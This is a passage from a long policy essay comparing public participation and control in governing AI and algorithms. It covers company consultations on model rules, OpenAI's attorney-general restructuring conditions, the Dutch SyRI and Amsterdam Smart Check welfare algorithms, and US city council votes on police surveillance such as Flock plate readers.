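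OpenAI's refusal to adopt the public's view on political targeting seems right. Someone who ranks four responses to one prompt sees a single user asking for help with a message, and has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. OpenAI also gave its reasons, which many consultations don't do. But the company judged its own objection to the public's view, and did not go back and ask participants whether they found the objection convincing or whether the final wording was what they had meant.

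The survey's effect is also hard to judge, because OpenAI had already committed itself six months earlier, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". The amendment it accepted was in line with that commitment. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

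### A national poll and a state deliberation

Anthropic has since surveyed much larger samples with more general questions. For the first Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025. AI companies were the least trusted institution in the survey, with 15 per cent trusting them to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. About 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but privacy and child safety were the only two of eight areas where a majority wanted it to have more than a minimal role. From a list of ways to make AI serve humanity, people most often chose making companies legally liable for harm.

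Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering result. But respondents chose from lists the company had written and made no recommendations. A month later, in *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic invited the public to send questions about AI and promised to report the specific actions it was taking to address them. On paper, this resembles the duty to account for each comment under the Aarhus Convention, but someone who gets no answer from Anthropic has no committee or court to turn to.

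California's exercise concerned state policy, not a particular model. Engaged California, the state's programme for consulting residents online, began with a pilot on recovery from the Los Angeles fires. In *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), the governor's office invited every resident to answer questions about AI and work. This stage ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held small online discussions, choosing participants by lottery from respondents who wanted to continue, as the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains.

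More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. They were a small share of the state's roughly 39 million people, and they had volunteered. Participants could respond to one another's arguments, which Huang and colleagues regretted not including in their own experiment. The state had asked about work, but participants also raised broader concerns. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the strongest support as making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

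By the time the report came out on 13 October 2026, Newsom had already signed SB 813, the law on voluntary audits, and issued his order on strengthening SB 53. The governor's office had promised only to find actions that residents would like the government to "consider". Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of that consideration will fall to his successor, who did not make the promise. Under AB 2103, a bill about the programme, the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the secretary of government operations would have authority to select future topics, and outside funders could not take part in choosing them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

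### How much power these exercises transfer

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for comparing such exercises. Like Arnstein's ladder, it measures how much power has moved, but it does so for specific steps in a decision. It starts from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or an agency, that can decide without anyone's approval.

- At L0, the authority decides alone.
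- At L1, a democratic process informs the authority, which chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- At L2, the process produces a decision ready to put into effect. The authority must do so unless it amends or vetoes the decision by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance.
- At L3, the decision is binding as long as it is feasible and within the scope agreed beforehand.
- At L4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, such as the planned release of a new model.
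- At L5, democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The other exercises rank no higher than L1 by the same definitions.

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who could refuse the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | L1 |
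| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | L1 |
| Anthropic Public Record | Anthropic | Anthropic | L0 or L1 |
| Engaged California | State officials | Governor and legislature | L1 |

Neither the participants nor anyone else could enforce the result in any of these cases. Anthropic could have reached L2 with little extra effort by announcing beforehand how it would turn statements into principles and on what grounds it would reject any. If it had promised to adopt the outcome, the exercise would have been at L3.

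A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they have time to deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its social networks, reaches L4 because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on general policy is only at L1. L1 is probably the right level for Engaged California until it can recruit a more representative group, because binding results would let 2,700 volunteers make law for everyone else in the state.

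A company that has committed to L3 can also go back to L0 when it dislikes the outcome, unless something outside the company binds it to its promise. The framework covers this under the "ability to bind", which may be technical or legal.

### An objective that the law can enforce

OpenAI has one legally enforceable objective, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and state attorneys general enforce a charity's duty to use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say when it set out to restructure its business.

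In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the company. Former employees, charities and academics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general's offices.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection subject to several conditions, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of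 the nonprofit can order safety measures, including halting the release of a model that the company would otherwise be free to release. OpenAI must also notify Jennings before significantly changing its governance.

An attorney general can enforce these conditions against OpenAI in court, unlike the results of any of the surveys. The conditions also avoid the mission's main weakness, its vagueness. A judge would struggle to decide whether a chatbot that flatters its users benefits all of humanity, but could easily establish who appointed a director or whether the company had given notice.

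The public has little direct say in this. Charity law generally leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a resident who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission usually has no standing to sue. Jennings and Bonta are elected, which makes this a public right in the broad sense, but they negotiated the terms in private. The nonprofit chose the members of the committee that can stop a release. The conditions do not cover the Model Spec, so OpenAI has as much control as before over the rules on political content or erotica.

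Some proposals would put representatives of the public on company boards. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed public directors for large corporations. Congress had done something similar in 1962 when it created Comsat, a satellite company with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that the organisation was planning to let wide swaths of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but it has not done so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint directors, but the public does not choose the trustees.

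Three directors on a board of fifteen can read the board papers and argue, but the other twelve can outvote them. Directors also normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, however they are chosen. The attorneys general let OpenAI's nonprofit keep choosing the directors but changed what the directors may take into account. A public seat without a similar change to directors' duties might achieve less.

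### Is more participation the answer?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that this demand does not answer a real need for legitimacy, and that it duplicates institutions that already govern AI. He also argues that participation uses up resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and that it is morally short-sighted, since the people taking part may overlook things that matter. Finally, he considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

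Ovadya and colleagues concede part of the point about legitimacy. They would leave most decisions to individual users, and see the strongest case for a democratic process where a decision affects third parties, people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify holding one. Chatbots' chattiness does not meet that test, but a rule about mass political persuasion does, because an election affects people who have never used a chatbot.

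Whether public consultation by a company duplicates the government's work depends on the subject. Consultation may add little where a regulator already approves the product. Ovadya and colleagues answer the charge of duplication by arguing that governments move slowly, that AI companies operate across borders, and that some governments are not very democratic themselves. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech would also probably prevent the government from dictating much of what a chatbot may write about politics, so the public may only be able to influence those rules through the company.

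The objection that participation takes too much time and money is fair against open meetings, which favour people with spare time. It is weaker against a paid random sample, which OpenAI and Anthropic can afford. The evidence supports Himmelreich's concern about moral short-sightedness. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional dependence on the chatbot. Giving participants better information and more time might fix this, but neither company has tried that when consulting the public on the rules for its models.

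Himmelreich's alternative has also worked better so far. Two state officials with ordinary legal powers won more concessions from OpenAI than a thousand survey participants did.

Other critics support participation but think companies misuse it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, use the term "participation-washing" for this misuse, in which a company collects people's time and ideas, still makes the decision itself, and can then claim to have listened. Groves and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed twelve practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. They found that it was expensive and scattered within companies, that some interviewees worried about exploiting participants, and that the labs had no incentive to be open about it. Huang and colleagues warned that their own work could distract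 from the need for public input into how companies are organised and governed.

There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI set out to deceive anyone. Both published their data and described the limits of their methods. The greater risk is that others will later shorten the description of these exercises to "the public helped to write the rules", which is inaccurate. Ovadya and colleagues offer their scale partly to help outsiders see when an organisation claims to be more democratic than it is. An advisory body can also disagree with whoever set it up. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed the city's welfare algorithm.

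Another reply is that who can challenge the rules matters more than who writes them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are protected from arbitrary power by being able to contest decisions effectively, rather than by having consented to them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) develops a legal version of this idea, arguing that individuals should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI systems make about them. For a chatbot's rules, this would mean that the company publishes the rule, anyone it affects can object, and someone independent of the company decides on the objection and gives reasons.

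Contestability helps people whom a consensus score overlooks. A member of a small religion who would lose every vote on Polis might still win an appeal with a good argument. Contestability also needs fewer resources than consulting everyone, because it is used only when somebody objects. But it mostly serves individuals after the event, a weakness that Mushkani and colleagues also saw in existing rights to contest decisions.

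Public input also needs a decision specific enough to challenge. Few people could say what they had lost because of a principle like "be helpful", and if one chatbot refuses to help them, they can usually try another. By contrast, someone whose benefits stop because of a city's algorithm knows what she has lost and can't apply to a different city instead.

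## Two Dutch welfare algorithms: one stopped by a court, one by a city

Two Dutch algorithms much like the one in the invented city are no longer in use. The national government used SyRI, a system that linked people's records to look for benefit and tax fraud, until the Hague District Court (2020) ruled against it. Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it that November. SyRI's opponents could take the state to court. In Amsterdam, an advisory council of people on benefits and their advocates told the city to stop, but the city continued for another twenty months.

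### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) had a legal basis from 2014, but officials had already been linking files for years. In a project launched in 2005, for example, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

A SyRI project began when at least two public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to link their files. The files could cover 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property, debts, pensions, benefits and past fines. A separate foundation gathered the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for warning signs, and more points for rarer ones. If a record's total reached a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the record and sent it to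 analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. If the analysts thought the person worth investigating, the minister sent a "risk report" to the bodies in the project, and to police or prosecutors who requested it and needed it for their work.

A risk report could stay in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person about it, but people could find out by asking. The public knew of only a few possible warning signs, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or a person with several lock-up garages who had just registered several vehicles. The state launched five projects under the new law, and confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

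### Who could sue

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued the state. The groups included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a civil rights platform, Privacy First and an association of psychotherapy practices. The trade union federation FNV later joined the case on their side.

Under the Dutch civil code, an organisation can go to court to protect the interests that its articles of association commit it to promote. The court allowed the human rights and privacy groups to sue on this basis, without having to produce anyone whom SyRI had flagged. It also allowed the psychotherapists' association to sue, because SyRI might process data about the psychotherapists' patients.

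The two writers had no standing because they could not show a concrete connection between themselves and SyRI's data. Few people could have shown one, since the state did not tell people that it had processed their records. If the right to sue had been limited to individuals, this secrecy would have largely protected the system from challenge. This is probably the best argument for letting organisations sue, and it applies to any algorithm used to sort people without their knowledge.

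The court also ruled that the National Client Participation Council, which represents people on benefits and consults the minister about welfare policy, could not bring a claim. The council was a consultative body without legal personality, and no law gave it the capacity to sue.

### Secrecy as a reason to stop the system

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the law provides for the interference and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the purposes the article lists, such as the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion.

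The court accepted much of the state's argument. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants said that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court did not require the state to prove beforehand that the system worked. It also did not object to risk profiles in principle.

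SyRI failed the fair-balance test largely because of what the state had kept secret. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. That is a reasonable worry about fraudsters, but the secrecy left the court unable to check the state's defence. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the state said it was a simple decision tree. The court assumed for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but it could not verify this, and the law allowed more advanced methods later.

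The court also could not check whether SyRI discriminated. With so much data, and with profiles applied only in poor districts, the model might have linked low income or a migration background to fraud. The court found that nobody outside the government could tell whether this had happened, and that people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report without knowing what had produced it. It ruled that SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", which was enough to make the law governing it unlawful.

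The court did not require full publication and left open the possibility that other safeguards could make up for keeping the model secret, but the law supplied too few. Each participating body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined files before a project began. The committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had also not carried out a privacy assessment for each project, although there had been only five.

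On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the SyRI provisions did not bind the successful claimants or the people whose interests they represented. Since Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands, this covered almost everyone in the country. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had supported the claimants. In a statement carried by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he called the ruling one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system.

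The claimants had also asked for the risk models from two projects, but the court refused because they could pursue disclosure through a separate administrative procedure. They stopped SyRI without learning how it worked. The state's refusal to disclose gave the court a reason to intervene, whereas in other cases disclosure often comes first and control later, if at all.

The government did not appeal. But the court had ruled against the SyRI law only "in its current form" and had left in place a general power for agencies to exchange data, so parliament could pass a new law with better safeguards. In 2024 parliament approved a wider law on data-sharing partnerships, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

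Collective litigation was also slow. The judgment came almost two years after the summons and six years after the SyRI law took effect. The court awarded the claimants €3,250.51 in costs, which is unlikely to have covered their expenses. Welfare recipients without a well-organised ally could not easily have brought such a case.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

When Amsterdam began designing its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019, its officials knew such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint article, republished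 by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reports that the city followed almost every recommendation for responsible AI.

The officials had serious reasons to try Smart Check. Caseworkers already decided which applications looked suspicious, and investigators could then demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had been a social worker and a fraud investigator, said more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". With a more accurate model, investigators would visit fewer homes, and the city would catch mistakes before applicants received money they would later have to repay. The city projected that Smart Check could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

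Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would first check whether the flag made sense, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

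The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city therefore ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had staff re-investigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
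|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged (17.68 ÷ 13.70 = 1.29). But among those it flagged, the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants.

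Whether the model counts as fair depends on the measure used. The figures imply that about 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 53 in 100 Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14 in every 100 applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 35 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot be fair by every measure, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

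To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among cases that had not. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards, the difference nearly disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were now at a greater disadvantage.

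### The council that could only advise

In the autumn of 2021, Amsterdam presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups that had a right to advise the city on welfare policy. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the council still had not approved it after two more meetings.

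In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It considered the use of age and similar variables discriminatory, and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Investigators also find honest mistakes, so that figure somewhat understates what the city was looking for, but the council's point holds for the large majority of applicants, who had nothing to correct.

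The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, reduced the total number of variables, and then went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Elected members of the city council had even less influence at this stage. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

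### What the pilot found

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check over a few months in 2023. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The training data was probably part of the reason. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have corrected this.

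The bias was harder to explain because it had reversed. In the earlier test, the model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, but now it wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported, since Lighthouse Reports published its code and data and the city's summary gives no figures. Both accounts say the project ended because the city could not rule out discrimination.

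De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it in late November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city ended Smart Check more because of the pilot results than because of the Participation Council's objection. After the reweighting, de Koning had reasoned that "because it was fair", the project could continue, so good pilot results would probably have kept it going. The council's complaint that the scoring was disproportionate would have been just as strong, and the city would have been just as free to ignore it. The city's research site says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development, which is fair if it refers to the changes to the model. The objection may also have made it politically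 harder to continue. Groot Wassink said later that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a biased algorithm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, had also urged it earlier that month to stop.

If one of the council's allies had sued, the SyRI judgment might not have helped much. Amsterdam had listed Smart Check in a public register, used a model that people could inspect, and described the human checks. When Lighthouse Reports asked for its documents and code in January 2023, the city handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. A claimant could no longer have argued that the system was secret, and would have had to show that it was discriminatory or disproportionate.

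Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) that transparency is meaningful only if it connects understanding with the possibility of action. By that standard, Amsterdam's openness served its alderman better than its welfare recipients. He could act on the pilot results, while the Participation Council understood the plan well enough in 2022 but could do nothing more about it. The journalists published their findings in June 2025, long after the city had stopped the algorithm.

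The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after Smart Check ended, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check. National law requires cities to involve welfare recipients, and a year later Amsterdam created a successor under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city's executive appoints the members and must expressly weigh any advice they submit on time, but it can reject that advice. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says is meant to give other people a turn.

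### Whether the city should have tried

De Zwart thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He also warned that correcting the model for nationality would not protect migrant women, for example, and that correcting it for migrant women might still leave those among them who live in certain postcodes worse off. The growing disadvantage for parents suggests that he was right to worry. Amnesty International (2023) goes further, stating that it has proved almost impossible in practice to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

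Caseworkers did not meet a standard of perfect equality either. The city's analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but the city went back to relying on their judgement when it dropped the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always maintained that the old process discriminated.

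The objection to the aim is therefore stronger than the objection to bias. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust that recipients faced. A better right of appeal might not have won them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the technology.

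De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system might need much of the same personal data and make as many mistakes, but a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Bodaar has since ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. The city also promised a report on bias among its human caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

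## City council approval of police surveillance technology

Some American councils vote on the surveillance technology their police use, whereas Amsterdam's councillors had no vote on the Smart Check pilot. Local laws based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, forbid the police to acquire or use surveillance technology until the elected council has approved it in public. The ACLU launched its campaign for these laws, Community Control Over Police Surveillance, in 2016, according to HKS Spotlight. By 2025, 24 cities and municipalities had passed such laws, the Wisconsin Examiner reported. The laws are a form of licensing in which politicians, rather than a specialist agency, grant the licence.

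### From impact report to vote

The ACLU's (2024) model bill requires a department to get the council's approval, after a public hearing, before it buys or borrows new surveillance technology or applies for a grant to pay for it. Covering grants and loans matters because a council that controls only the budget has no say over equipment that costs the city nothing. Most of the laws also require the department to write an impact report and a use policy for each technology, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers. The impact report describes what information the technology will gather and how that could affect residents, and the use policy sets out what the department may do with the data.

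Oakland, California, created a Privacy Advisory Commission after a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub. CityLab (2019) reported that emails revealed the hub's real purpose was to spy on protesters. A City of Oakland staff report proposed that the commission have nine members, at least six of them residents, appointed by the mayor with the council's approval. The commission spent 18 months developing a surveillance technology ordinance, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). The ordinance protects whistleblowers and bans non-disclosure agreements, so a vendor cannot make secrecy a condition of sale.

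In Oakland, the commission gives its advice before the council votes. A draft of the law, the City of Oakland's *Oakland Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2017), required that the public have at least 15 days before the hearing to read the documents and the commission's recommendation, and let the council approve a technology only if the benefits outweighed the costs. EFF, a digital rights group, praises Oakland for making clear that approval should not be the default. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) banned biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

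*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) describes the city's 2019 law. City employees, not residents, carry out the first review. Departments must publish the documents at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, considers them. The Board must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil rights before it passes the policy as a law. Unlike SB 53, San Francisco's law lets anyone affected by a substantiated breach sue if the city has not corrected it within 30 days of a written complaint.

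Seattle's 2013 law on surveillance equipment did not stop the police from quietly acquiring software to monitor social media, which caused an uproar in 2016, according to the Madison Park Times' *Seattle Council updating legislation regulating surveillance technology*. The Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) replaced that law, and the ACLU of Washington (2017) noted that the new law covers software as well as hardware. It also requires departments to hold at least one community meeting, with written responses to comments, before seeking the council's approval, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2017), which campaigns against federal surveillance.

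Council approval depends on someone recognising that a purchase falls under the law. In San Francisco, the department making the purchase answers a list of questions to determine this. In Seattle, staff screen purchases, and the chief technology officer must tell the council about any surveillance technology that a department acquired outside the process, according to the City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026). *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019), a study of Seattle's law, found that city employees sometimes did not realise that technologies on the city's list of surveillance technologies relied on algorithms or machine learning. The council was therefore voting on some AI systems without being told that they were AI.

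### Oakland's plate readers

Automated licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and turn the images into a database that police can search. Flock Safety sells them to police departments across the country and lets departments share their data, so a search in one city can cover cars in another.

Oakland's privacy commission had the police department's impact statement and proposed use policy for license plate readers on its agenda in October 2022, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet* (2022). Three years later, the police wanted a new contract with Flock, and the commission voted 4–2 against it, citing privacy concerns, according to the Piedmont Exedra. More than 100 people then signed up to speak at a council committee, most of them opposed. The committee split 2–2, so the contract would not go to the full council, according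 to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

The proposal went to the council anyway, and in December 2025 the council voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract covering nearly 300 cameras. According to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, the council's conditions included quarterly independent audits and a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities. The commission and the speakers may have helped bring about these conditions, but they could not stop the contract. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no such power either, although in Oakland the elected councillors at least had to reject the commission's advice by a public vote.

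In August 2026, after the council had approved the Flock contract, a local reporter told the Oakland Review of Books that, according to the police, the city had still not executed it (*What's with Oakland's Flock contract?*, 2026).

### How San Diego switched its cameras off

San Diego put cameras in its streetlights about a decade ago as part of a $30 million project to measure traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, and began using them to solve crimes in 2018. Residents objected, and the cameras were switched off in 2020. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, one of the groups that fought the cameras. The city later passed its own surveillance ordinance. Under the amended version (City of San Diego, 2024), the council authorises a technology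 by adopting a legally enforceable use policy.

San Diego police have used Flock since 2023, on about 500 cameras. The city's ordinance requires the council to review each surveillance technology every year, and in 2025 the council let the police keep using Flock. In the autumn of 2026, refugee and civil liberties groups sued the city to shut the network down (Voice of San Diego, *Activists Sue City to Block Flock*, 2026). A council committee voted in October to end its use, but the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*, 2026).

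Then it emerged that the police had used the plate readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), two more councillors who had supported the technology in 2025 then changed sides, which gave its opponents enough votes to override a veto. The council's president moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0 to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras, but renewed it for dozens of other police technologies.

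The police replied that they had used the readers in only six internal investigations, each about specific allegations, and that the rules allowed this. If the police were right, the council had approved a policy that permitted the same use of the readers that later outraged it. An annual review is useful in such a case because councillors can withdraw permission without proving that anyone broke the rules.

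By noon the day after the decision, every officer except two administrators had lost access to the network. The city kept data already impounded as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete anything that officers had not downloaded. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off such a network.

### Cities without such a law

Councils can also drop Flock by letting its contract end. Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to do so in August 2026 after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Albany, California, turned down a replacement contract that would have reduced the number of cameras (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). Newburgh, New York, ended its contract after months of "emotional back and forth" (Guerra, 2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*).

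Rebecca Rathmell, a councillor in Binghamton, New York, said in August that more than 80 municipalities in 28 states had ended plate-reader contracts with Flock in the past five years. She was arguing for her own city to do the same, so her count may be too high. But if it and the count of 24 surveillance ordinances are roughly right, most of these places had no such ordinance and ended their contracts using ordinary contracting powers.

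Binghamton's council does not have that power. The city's contracts with Flock leave termination to the mayor, so the council could only pass a resolution urging him to act, according to Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). An ordinance like San Diego's would have given the council a binding vote on a fixed date.

A council vote also does not control what a vendor does. Mountain View, California, ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access its camera data without the police department's knowledge, according to a caption in Gokhale (2025), *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*. In El Cerrito, near Oakland, residents complained in August 2026 that Flock's cameras were still standing after the deadline for their removal, according to Bailey (2026), *El Cerrito residents demand removal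 of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*.

### Proposition E and what happens when a council does nothing

Councils often fail to decide, and the outcome then depends on whether the law treats inaction as approval or rejection. In Seattle, the police switched off a network that could track people's phones and other wireless devices, pending the council's approval of a privacy policy. The council never approved one, which had the same effect as a veto, and the city eventually paid a contractor to remove the equipment.

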